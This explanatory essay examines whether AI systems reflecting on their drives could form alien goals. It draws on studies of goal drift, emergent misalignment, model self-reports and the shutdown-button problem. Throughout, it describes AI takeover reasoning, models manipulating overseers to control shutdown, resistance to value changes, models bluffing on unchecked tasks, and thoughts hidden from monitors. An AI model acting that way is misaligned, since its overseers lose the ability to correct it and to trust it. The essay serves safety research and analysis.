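Pope thinks the second route is riskier, because a model's values come much more from its data than from its architecture, and models that choose or write their own training data could drift in strange directions. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. He also doubts that an AI can get far in a new field without collecting new data there.

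### Whether alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite of Soares's claim. When developers train a model on human ratings, they usually build a second network, the reward model, that predicts how good an output is. Millidge points out that the reward model is often just a small addition to a large model and works well without much effort. He thinks that, in general, judging is easier than doing. It is easier to check a proof than to find one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. A judge can also be cautious and treat anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas an agent that never tries anything unfamiliar won't achieve much. And since people write about their values constantly, he expects a language model to learn those values as part of learning about the world.

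This is a good argument that capable AIs will understand human values. Soares can accept that, since the OpenMind AI answers moral questions well. He and Millidge disagree about whether that understanding will control what the AI does. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how developers can instil values in the part of a system that acts from habit rather than planning. He also concedes that a policy trained hard against a weaker reward model can find that model's mistakes.

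Judging is easier than doing only when the judge can see what happened. People can oppose a new plague without knowing how to make one, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a 400-page report on a vaccine is honest. A rater faced with the fake breakthrough has the same difficulty. In Redwood Research's experience, current models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, and often seem to be bluffing. Redwood also found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 less well aligned in practice than Anthropic's descriptions would suggest. These are impressions from heavy use, not a controlled experiment, but they fit the view that models behave well roughly to the extent that someone can check what they do.

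### Who does the learning

Steven Byrnes, who reviewed this dispute in 2025, thinks the two sides are partly picturing different AIs. He breaks open-ended progress into three steps: coming up with ideas, picking out the good ones, and building on them. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes thinks Pope explains how culture passes ideas on but leaves out how people select them and build on them.

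He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. In his version, a designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes, and returns today. She finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and playing video games to satisfy the curiosity she meant for exploring their surroundings. Their brains' design has barely changed, but they have produced this new situation themselves by running the three steps for thousands of generations.

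Byrnes finds Millidge's optimism reasonable as long as people and AIs run the three steps together, as when a programmer works with a chatbot, because each discovery then passes through someone who can say what they think of it. An AI that runs all three steps alone keeps producing new concepts and options, and its old drives must still work as these accumulate. Byrnes doubts that studying models that still depend on people for selecting and building can settle whether the drives would. When he wrote, he thought no publicly available model did these two steps to any significant degree.

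He also rejects Pope's idea that the need for new data will hold an autonomous AI back. Some scientists learn far more from each experiment than others because they choose better experiments, and there are hundreds of thousands of published papers that nobody has analysed well. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, but he says only that an AI's obedient motive would neither survive all this by default nor be doomed.

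### Whether the argument needs a jump

Byrnes expects the change to take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years. AI companies release new models every few months, so if the change is that slow, the argument has to hold across generations of models.

This could happen through drift. An essay from Redwood Research suggests that AI systems become more likely to be misaligned the more times developers modify them, and compares the effect to adding a tiny reward for misalignment. Traits can also pass from one model to another. Companies often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, and in a 2026 interview the AI researcher Owain Evans discusses the risk that this passes on unwanted traits. Removing visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because a trait could survive in subtler patterns, or appear in one of the cheaper models but not another.

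Whether drift adds up depends on what developers can detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation moves a model's values 1 unit further from where they should be, and that the developers then remove a fifth of the total drift. The drift levels off at 4 units, because each new generation brings it to 5 and the correction takes it back to 4. Now suppose that each generation also adds a tenth of a unit that none of the developers' tests detect. After 50 generations, this undetected drift has reached 5 units if it always goes in the same direction, and it is still growing. If its direction is random each time, it typically reaches only about 0.7 units.

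So slow consolidation could do much of what a jump does, but it needs a steady push in one direction that nobody can see. The pressure to seem to have done well could plausibly provide this push, since it rewards whatever the tests miss. But a slow change gives people many more chances to notice something odd, compare a model with its predecessors, and go back to an older version. For premise 5 to hold without a jump, people would have to gradually lose the ability to correct their models, perhaps by leaving more and more of the checking to the models.

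### How fast capability has grown

Past trends can't settle the dispute, but they do bear on how much warning people might get. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Progress got faster once and has since been fairly steady, with nothing yet like the kink that Soares sees in human history.

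METR, which tests what AI agents can do, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and three and a half minutes for GPT-4, though in March METR found an error that had inflated recent figures by up to a fifth. It later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure. If a 16-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, after a year. Even a smooth trend can therefore leave overseers little time to adapt. These results also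 weaken one of Millidge's arguments from 2024, that AI agents were struggling with long tasks.

The developers' own reports bear most directly on Pope's first route. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

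An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Going by these figures, AIs already generate a good deal of the work, and people still do much of the selecting. Pope's kink would come when AI contributions overtake human ones. Anthropic's estimate rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months.

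## What current models do when they reflect

Current models write much of their developers' code but seldom change their own weights, so researchers can't just watch a model turn its drives into final goals. Researchers have instead tested parts of the argument, such as whether models' preferences become more consistent, whether models keep their goals over a long task, and what models talk about when given no task. Some of this evidence consists of models' statements about themselves, which may not reflect what drives them.

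### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Premise 2 would be easier to believe if models already became more consistent as they became more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to choose A.

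They then fitted each model's choices to a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the alternative has 0, and each has a variance of ½, the model picks the parrot about 84% of the time. When one set of averages predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences lie on something like a single scale.

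The fit improved steadily as models got larger. Preference cycles, which a money pump exploits, fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

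These preferences still fall short of an ideal agent's. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate just under 1% could leave about 200,000 cycles. Many of these may involve outcomes the model hardly distinguishes, but an agent that looked for its own inconsistencies, as Omohundro expects agents to do, would still have many to find.

The study's main limitation is that it compares different models and doesn't follow any one model as it changes. None of the 23 models had reflected on its preferences and made them more consistent. Any consistency they have came from training, so the result fits consolidation by gradient descent better than consolidation by reflection.

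Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities become more similar across models as models get larger, probably because the models learn from overlapping data. This is some evidence against premise 3, since the larger models didn't end up with very different utilities despite differences between companies' training runs. But models can agree about 500 familiar outcomes and still disagree about options that are new to all of them.

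On premise 4, the models' preferences were sometimes disturbing but not alien. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models, however, were mostly averse to gaining power by coercion.

The researchers also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to the reversals that would change their preferences most. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values, though other researchers have reported that models sometimes try to prevent such changes without being told to.

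### When the answer depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that answers like these reveal stable preferences. They put opinion-survey questions to five leading models and varied only trivial features, such as whether the answer scale ran up or down, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

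In another of their experiments, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed only in cultural tone, sometimes immediately and sometimes after explaining their reasons. Explaining first significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. On the researchers' measure, the effect was 0.77 for preferences between a long-term and a short-term outlook, compared with 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy. If a few sentences of reasoning can change a preference that much, the preferences a model shows when it must answer with a single letter may not be the ones it would use when deciding how to change itself.

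Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding about lives in different countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when given a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when given a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair of the 11 countries. They concluded that the model's answers resulted largely from how researchers had asked the question.

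The neutral answer might itself be a product of training. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright. But a large exchange rate need not reflect a strong preference either. They assume that the utility of saving N lives in country X is

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where *a* measures how much the number matters and *b* depends on the country. If *a* is the same for both countries, N₁ lives in one are worth N₂ lives in the other when

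N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

As an invented example, suppose *b* differs by 0.23 between two countries and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of lives, the model would favour one country only about 59% of the time. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1. If *a* is 0.1, because the model hardly attends to the number of lives, the same difference in *b* gives a rate of 10 to 1. This model would have a small bias and a poor grasp of quantity, which is a different problem from thinking that one person is worth ten others.

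Khan and colleagues' check was about how models compare lives, so it doesn't overturn the finding that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences. They also acknowledge that models may have stable preferences in particular circumstances. Still, their results make it hard to say which of a model's preferences reflection would start from.

### Errors that don't add up to a goal

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing them about. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by asking whether models fail in the same way each time. They split a model's error into two parts,

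error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10 and a model always says 7, all its error is bias. If it says 5 half the time and 15 the other half, all its error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

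Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

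A larger share of variance doesn't have to mean more variance, as an invented comparison shows.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Larger model | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Larger model, averaging 32 attempts | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.11 |

Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks varied less and made fewer mistakes than the smaller ones, but they counted as more incoherent because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course, so their bias fell faster than their variance.

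Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their work is evidence against the picture of a single-minded AI, at least for models like those they tested. It is weaker evidence about premise 2, because all their tasks except the open-ended safety questions had well-defined targets, and the researchers think the training objectives in their tasks were close to the intended ones. They worry that where the objective is wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. The argument about reflection concerns this case, because it starts from a model whose training rewarded some of the wrong things.

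The last row of the table is based on another of their results, that averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts but leaves bias unchanged. They point out that averaging seldom works for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. An agent could, however, reflect on its own values many times before acting. Its conclusions might then be much more consistent than its ordinary work, though any bias would remain.

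### Goals that change during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an AI agent keeps the goal its instructions give it. They put four language models in charge of an imaginary company's share portfolio. In some runs, the instructions told the agent to maximize profits, and then news stories and emails from investors pressed it to cut carbon emissions instead, without ordering it to. In other runs, the goals were reversed. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal than in a run without pressure. A score of 0.2 means a drop of 20 percentage points, such as from 80% to 60%.

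When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its one and only goal greatly reduced drift. The most effective emails appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by arguing that a change of strategy would help pension funds. This modestly supports premise 1, because it suggests that drives from training kept influencing the agent alongside the goal in its instructions.

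Arike and colleagues also looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI comes to treat an instrumental goal as a permanent one. They told the agent to make money first so that it could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its original goal after 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against that goal in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 steps of making money, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the shares it already held.

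The agents seem to have been imitating their own records. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one long, meaningless message, drift mostly fell, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

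Newer models drift less on their own but can still pick up drift from another model's work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked them to continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Some others, such as the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering, usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments, and small changes in the record could alter what many of the others did.

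In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The researchers don't know whether the models that kept pursuing profit missed the new instruction or chose to ignore it. If reasoning helps a model notice its instructions, more reasoning doesn't always take it further from the goal in those instructions.

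These studies show a kind of path dependence you would expect from premise 3, since an agent's early choices affect what it later treats as its aim. But the goals came from the prompt, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge, and the agents weren't considering whether to keep them. Copying a pattern in the record is much simpler than judging a drive and deciding to drop it. Copying could still matter for an agent that keeps notes for months, because the next model to read them may mistake an early lapse for policy.

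### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Gradient descent can change a model's behavior far outside the cases it trains on. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models further training, called fine-tuning, on computer code with security holes. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and society. The model might still refuse direct harmful requests, so the training hadn't simply disabled its safeguards. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

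Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in several families of models. They even managed it with a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest change one can make to a layer of a network. If W is the layer's table of weights, the adapter replaces it with

W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are two lists of numbers. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W has 16 million entries, but u and v have only 8,000 between them. The adapter measures how strongly the input matches the pattern v and adds that much of u to the output. A change this simple has little room for a new set of values. More plausibly, it strengthens something the model already had, such as a general idea of an untrustworthy adviser that it learned from human writing.

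This result looks somewhat like Ngo's value systematization. "Write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people" both fit the training examples, and the model seems to have moved some way towards the broader one. This is the clearest sign among the studies here that gradient descent could turn a narrow habit into a general disposition. The result doesn't support premise 4, because giving harmful advice and wanting power are familiar human vices.

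Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies across questions and is partly predictable. A model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried fitted the narrow examples equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere, so the spread of misalignment doesn't seem to be an accident of the order in which the model learned things. This matters for premise 3 because developers have some chance of preventing a change in values if they can forecast it from the model's earlier state.

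In all these experiments, people chose the training data without the model's input, so the results don't show whether a model that expected such a change would try to prevent it.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

The closest thing to unguided reflection in these studies is a conversation between two copies of the same model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes connecting two copies with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to effusive thanks and poetic or spiritual language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about themes like cosmic unity, sometimes with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of ordinary sentences. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness"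 appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role in them, sometimes a harmful one. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described the copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop".

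A loop of this kind can turn a mild tendency into an extreme one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each copy's reply is 1.2 times as warm as the message it has just read. After 7 turns the conversation would be about 3.6 times as warm as it began, and after 30 turns about 237 times as warm if nothing interrupted it. A person talking to the model would normally interrupt it by changing the subject or ending the conversation.

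The same system card contains evidence that this was not a model discovering its final goal. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual material appeared. An agent that wanted to reach that state would have kept going. When Anthropic showed the model the transcripts, it described the state as joyful and wrote that such conversations should continue, but a model can enjoy something it is shown without steering towards it.

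The result bears on premises 3 and 4. The conversations ended far from where they began, in a place that surprised the developers. But nearly all of them ended in the same place, which suggests that small differences between them mattered little. That place was also recognizably human, since Anthropic noted its resemblance to Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. And the copies weren't deciding anything. Their weights stayed the same, and nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

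Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, includes the same test. *Section 7*, an independent set of notes on that document, reports that uncertainty was the most common theme, in 50% of the conversations, and that 55% ended in coherent "meta-loops" instead of bliss or strings of emoji. So what a model does when left to itself can change from one version to the next. If Anthropic's training caused the change, developers have some control over this behavior, even if they don't fully understand it.

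### Whether models' reports about themselves are reliable

When people ask a model whether it endorses its drives, its answer depends a great deal on how they ask. The research group Eleos AI interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic's system card and found that simple prompt changes could make it claim to be a person denied rights, or dismiss itself as a sophisticated pattern-matcher. By default it said it was uncertain. Anthropic points out that it trained its models to be helpful to users rather than to report accurately on their internal states.

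Training can also make a model's reports about itself more stable without making them more accurate. According to *Section 5*, from the same notes on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that model to have the most stable and coherent view of itself of any it had trained. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later model, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have learned to give approved answers when asked about itself. It is hard to tell by interview whether a model is at peace with its values or has learned to sound that way, since both kinds of model would give much the same answers.

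Models' reports of their goals sometimes match their behaviour. Arike and colleagues asked their trading agents at the end of each run what goal they were following, and the models that drifted most also stated the wrong goal most often. But the goal was written in the instructions, and the agents could read their own trades. A model has no such record of a drive in its weights, and Pope's doubts about introspection apply to drives of that kind.

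A model's choices are better evidence of its drives than its answers in interviews. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to carry out whichever it preferred, with doing nothing among the options. It ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, but only 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. In a separate test with 850 simulated users, it was also most likely to end conversations involving things like requests for harmful content. These results agree with what the model says about disliking harm, so the dislike is probably a real drive. They don't show whether the model would keep that drive if it could change itself, because the same training taught it both to refuse harmful requests and to say that it dislikes them.

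Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple mathematical tools, to read an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the preferences exist somewhere in the network rather than forming only when the model answers, though the probes were trained on the same forced choices that Khan and colleagues criticize.

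One set of self-reports comes close to the question of self-modification. *Model Welfare*, also part of the notes on Anthropic's system cards, describes a test in which seven versions of Claude rated how they felt about 18 aspects of their situation. They gave the lowest ratings to deprecation (being retired from use) and to having no input on their successors. These low ratings could be an early form of the interest in shaping a successor that AI 2027 imagines in Agent-4. They could also come from the many stories and essays in which AIs resent these things.

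## Whether unfamiliar goals would be dangerous, and whether reflection can be guided

An AI that reached an alien final goal through reflection would not necessarily hurt anyone, since many people pursue goals that others find strange without harming anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would be dangerous if it were far more capable than people, because it could reorganize the world around its goal and would have no reason to stop.

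### Why a strange goal might leave no room for people

An AI that wants only to prove one theorem can fully achieve its goal. In a passage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large mixture of preferences probably has at least one that is open-ended, meaning that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. One such preference is enough to make the whole mixture insatiable. As a made-up example, if each of 50 drives independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

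Such an AI has a use for the land, sunlight and metals that people depend on. If none of its drives gives any weight to people, it loses nothing it values by taking these resources.

Values that are nearly right may not help either. An older argument, the *fragility of value*, holds that two sets of values can lead to the same judgments about ordinary situations but different ones about extreme situations. An agent powerful enough to create the best possible world by one set of values may then create a world that is nearly worthless by the other, as in Yudkowsky's example of human values without boredom. He doesn't expect current methods to get even that close to human values.

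Carlsmith has doubts about this argument. The usual reasons for believing it also imply that two people with slightly different values would each build a future the other found worthless, and he hasn't seen anyone work it out rigorously. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that cared a little about how things go by other people's standards. He accepts the argument for AIs that optimize long-term outcomes extremely hard, and agrees that current methods would probably give such an AI motives too strange to pass the test, but he replies that nobody should be trying to build that kind of AI.

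### An AI that turns down the chance

Carlsmith borrows two terms from Yudkowsky. A *sovereign* AI has values so good that people could safely let it run the future even if it accepted no correction. A *corrigible* AI doesn't want exactly what people want, but it doesn't try to take over and lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, though it would do good things afterwards. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions, never take over, and help people decide what to build next.

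On his account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how content it is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants the power on offer, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the rogue act itself. To see how these interact, let A be how much better the AI would do by succeeding than by behaving, F how much worse it would do by failing, R its aversion to the act, and p its chance of success. It goes rogue if

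pA − (1 − p)F − R > 0.

The table uses invented numbers, with A at 2 and F at 20.

| Situation | p | R | Total | Goes rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success almost certain, mild aversion | 0.999 | 1 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Options restricted, mild aversion | 0.9 | 1 | −1.2 | No |
| Success almost certain, strong aversion | 0.999 | 3 | −1.02 | No |
| Success almost certain, by a route the aversion hardly covers | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.78 | Yes |

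Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover will be so easy that even a slight wish for power would lead an AI to attempt it. Carlsmith thinks they conclude too quickly that an AI with some drive favouring takeover will make the attempt. Restricting an AI's options could be enough to prevent it, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the research on making later ones safe. He concedes the problem in the table's last row, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying may find a way to power that involves nothing it considers a lie.

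Carlsmith wants the aversion to apply to actions, not their results. An agent that wants as few lies as possible might tell one now to prevent five later. An agent with a rule against lying would refuse to tell that one, even if refusing leads it to tell five later. He wants instruction-following to work the same way. If people tell the AI to shut down, it does, even though it then won't follow any instructions tomorrow. It can still spend ten years making someone money, but only because its instructions call for that.

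Rules like this may still work if the AI learns them slightly wrong. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is safe as long as the two also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Two honest people can also disagree about whether some far-fetched statement would be a lie. Carlsmith compares this AI to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but still recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs. Recognizing a cat takes a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. A rule against lying is like recognition, because it excludes some options and leaves the AI to choose among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong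 restraints lead to takeover.

This is a gap in the case for doom, though the comparison with classifiers has a weakness. Classifiers fail badly on images designed to fool them. An AI working hard at a long task searches through many options and may similarly settle on an action that the rule wrongly allows, even if the AI has no wish to break the rule.

### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better near-term target than a sovereign, but they doubt that current methods can produce it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces part of their online supplement, explains why with a puzzle that their institute gave to mathematicians at workshops. In the puzzle, an AI ranks outcomes by U₁, which favours following the user's instructions, until somebody presses a button. It then ranks them by U₂, which favours shutting down cleanly. While the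 AI is using U₁, it would rather nobody pressed the button, and if it can edit its own code, it will delete the part that makes the button work.

A programmer might therefore give it a single function V, equal to U₁ if nobody has ever pressed the button and to U₂ if somebody has. The AI now has no reason to delete the code, but it cares whether you press the button. If it expects 10 units from working and 6 from shutting down, it gains by stopping you from pressing it. If the programmer rescales the two functions so that both are worth 10, the AI is indifferent at first. But if a setback lowers what it expects from working to 7, it gains 3 units by getting you to press the button, perhaps by frightening you. Nobody at the workshops found a good solution.

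Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign of a general difficulty. They think the reasoning an AI uses to get around obstacles in a hard problem also gets it around its developers' restrictions, so they expect that training it both to solve hard problems and to obey restrictions will damage one or the other.

Carlsmith thinks this research has focused too much on agents that maximize one utility function throughout their lives. His instruction-follower doesn't compare futures in which it is running with futures in which it isn't, so a setback gives it no reason to frighten anyone. He accepts that the tension returns when people ask it to pursue a ten-year goal, because the restraint then gets in the way. The restraint must also be strong enough that ambition doesn't override it, but not so strong that the AI is too preoccupied with never breaking it to be useful.

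### Whether reflection would dissolve the restraints

The restraints also have to last. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that starts out committed to honesty might think further, decide that honesty is misguided or that something else outweighs it, and begin deceiving people.

Rules about actions are vulnerable to self-modification in a way that goals aren't. An AI that wants giant cheesecakes protects its goal because losing it would mean fewer cheesecakes. But editing your own weights isn't a lie, so an AI whose only restraint was a rule against lying could remove the rule without breaking it. The rule covers only what the AI does now, which helps make it safe but also gives the AI no reason to preserve it. Carlsmith raises a version of this problem, in which an AI that won't lie builds another AI to lie for it. He answers that building such a successor is another kind of rogue behaviour,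 so a method that reliably stops an AI from resisting shutdown would probably stop this too. This seems right if the AI's restraint is the broad one, to follow instructions, and the instructions cover changes to itself. It helps less if the AI's values shift during ordinary thinking, without any step the AI would recognize as a modification.

He also asks for less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He says that trusting an AI to act well through every future change in its psychology means relying on an intimidating amount of good generalization. A corrigible AI has to behave well only at its current level of ability and in the situations it meets. Developers could limit capability increases to settings where the AI has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it at the new level before giving it any real power. He grants that an ontological shift could still disrupt an AI's concept of lying.

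Carlsmith's main protection against reflection is therefore to limit how far an AI can change between checks. That requires developers to control the pace of change, but premise 5 is that they won't be able to. He calls a future that relies on AIs with alien drives extremely scary, and hopes that early AIs will help people find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Practising reflection under supervision

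One idea from the debate over Turner's diamond-loving AI is that developers could treat reflection as one more situation to train on. Carlsmith's general recipe for safe motives suggests how this might work. Developers would first train an AI in settings where misbehaviour can't succeed, and make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new cases until they could predict it, and only then expose it to real opportunities to misbehave.

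Applied to reflection, this might mean asking a model to think at length about its own drives and propose changes to itself, without the power to carry them out. Developers would grade the proposals, but keep some exercises out of training, such as much longer reflections or conflicts the model had never faced, to see whether the lessons carried over. Carlsmith suggests holding back some tests because those used in training would lose their value as warnings.

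The model would have to reflect in the same way when its conclusions had real consequences. Carlsmith describes a favourable case, in which developers check a random sample of an AI's real work and the AI can't tell which pieces they will check. Random checks can still miss rare failures. If 10 out of 10,000 reflections went wrong and reviewers looked at 1% of them, they would have only about a 10% chance of catching any of the failures. That may be good enough if people can reverse a bad reflection, but not if a single one could let the AI escape their control.

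Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this training to instil a brittle proxy, such as skill at producing reflections that graders like. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes how that could happen. The commenter thinks people feel rewarded for thinking of themselves as good, so many of their deepest desires concern what sort of person to be. But an AI trained mainly to get results, while a second AI monitors its thoughts, may learn only to avoid disobedient thoughts, and a smarter version may learn to think them in a form the monitor can't read.

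### Philosophy done the human way

Carlsmith also wants AIs to do what he calls human-like philosophy. Philosophers often ask how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and look for a reflective equilibrium. An AI in a changing world will have to do the same. For instance, it might have to decide whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case, but people would still care how the AI extended it. Carlsmith therefore says "human-like" rather than "correct", and thinks that teaching an AI to reason this way may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics.

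He doesn't think everything depends on this. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, and people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He worries most about manipulation. AIs far more capable than their users will probably be able to influence them in ways nobody has thought about before, some of which may be too complicated for people to judge. If the AIs apply the concept of manipulation in a way that people would reject, people may not be able to tell.

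Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to know how humans do philosophy. The difficulty is getting it to reason that way when it decides what to do. People can reward good reasoning only if they recognize it, and no experiment shows whether an ethical conclusion is right. He would start with AIs that merely don't go rogue and use their help with the harder problem. Even if this succeeded, his earlier point about idealized values would apply, because an AI that reflected as a person does might also have several possible endpoints.

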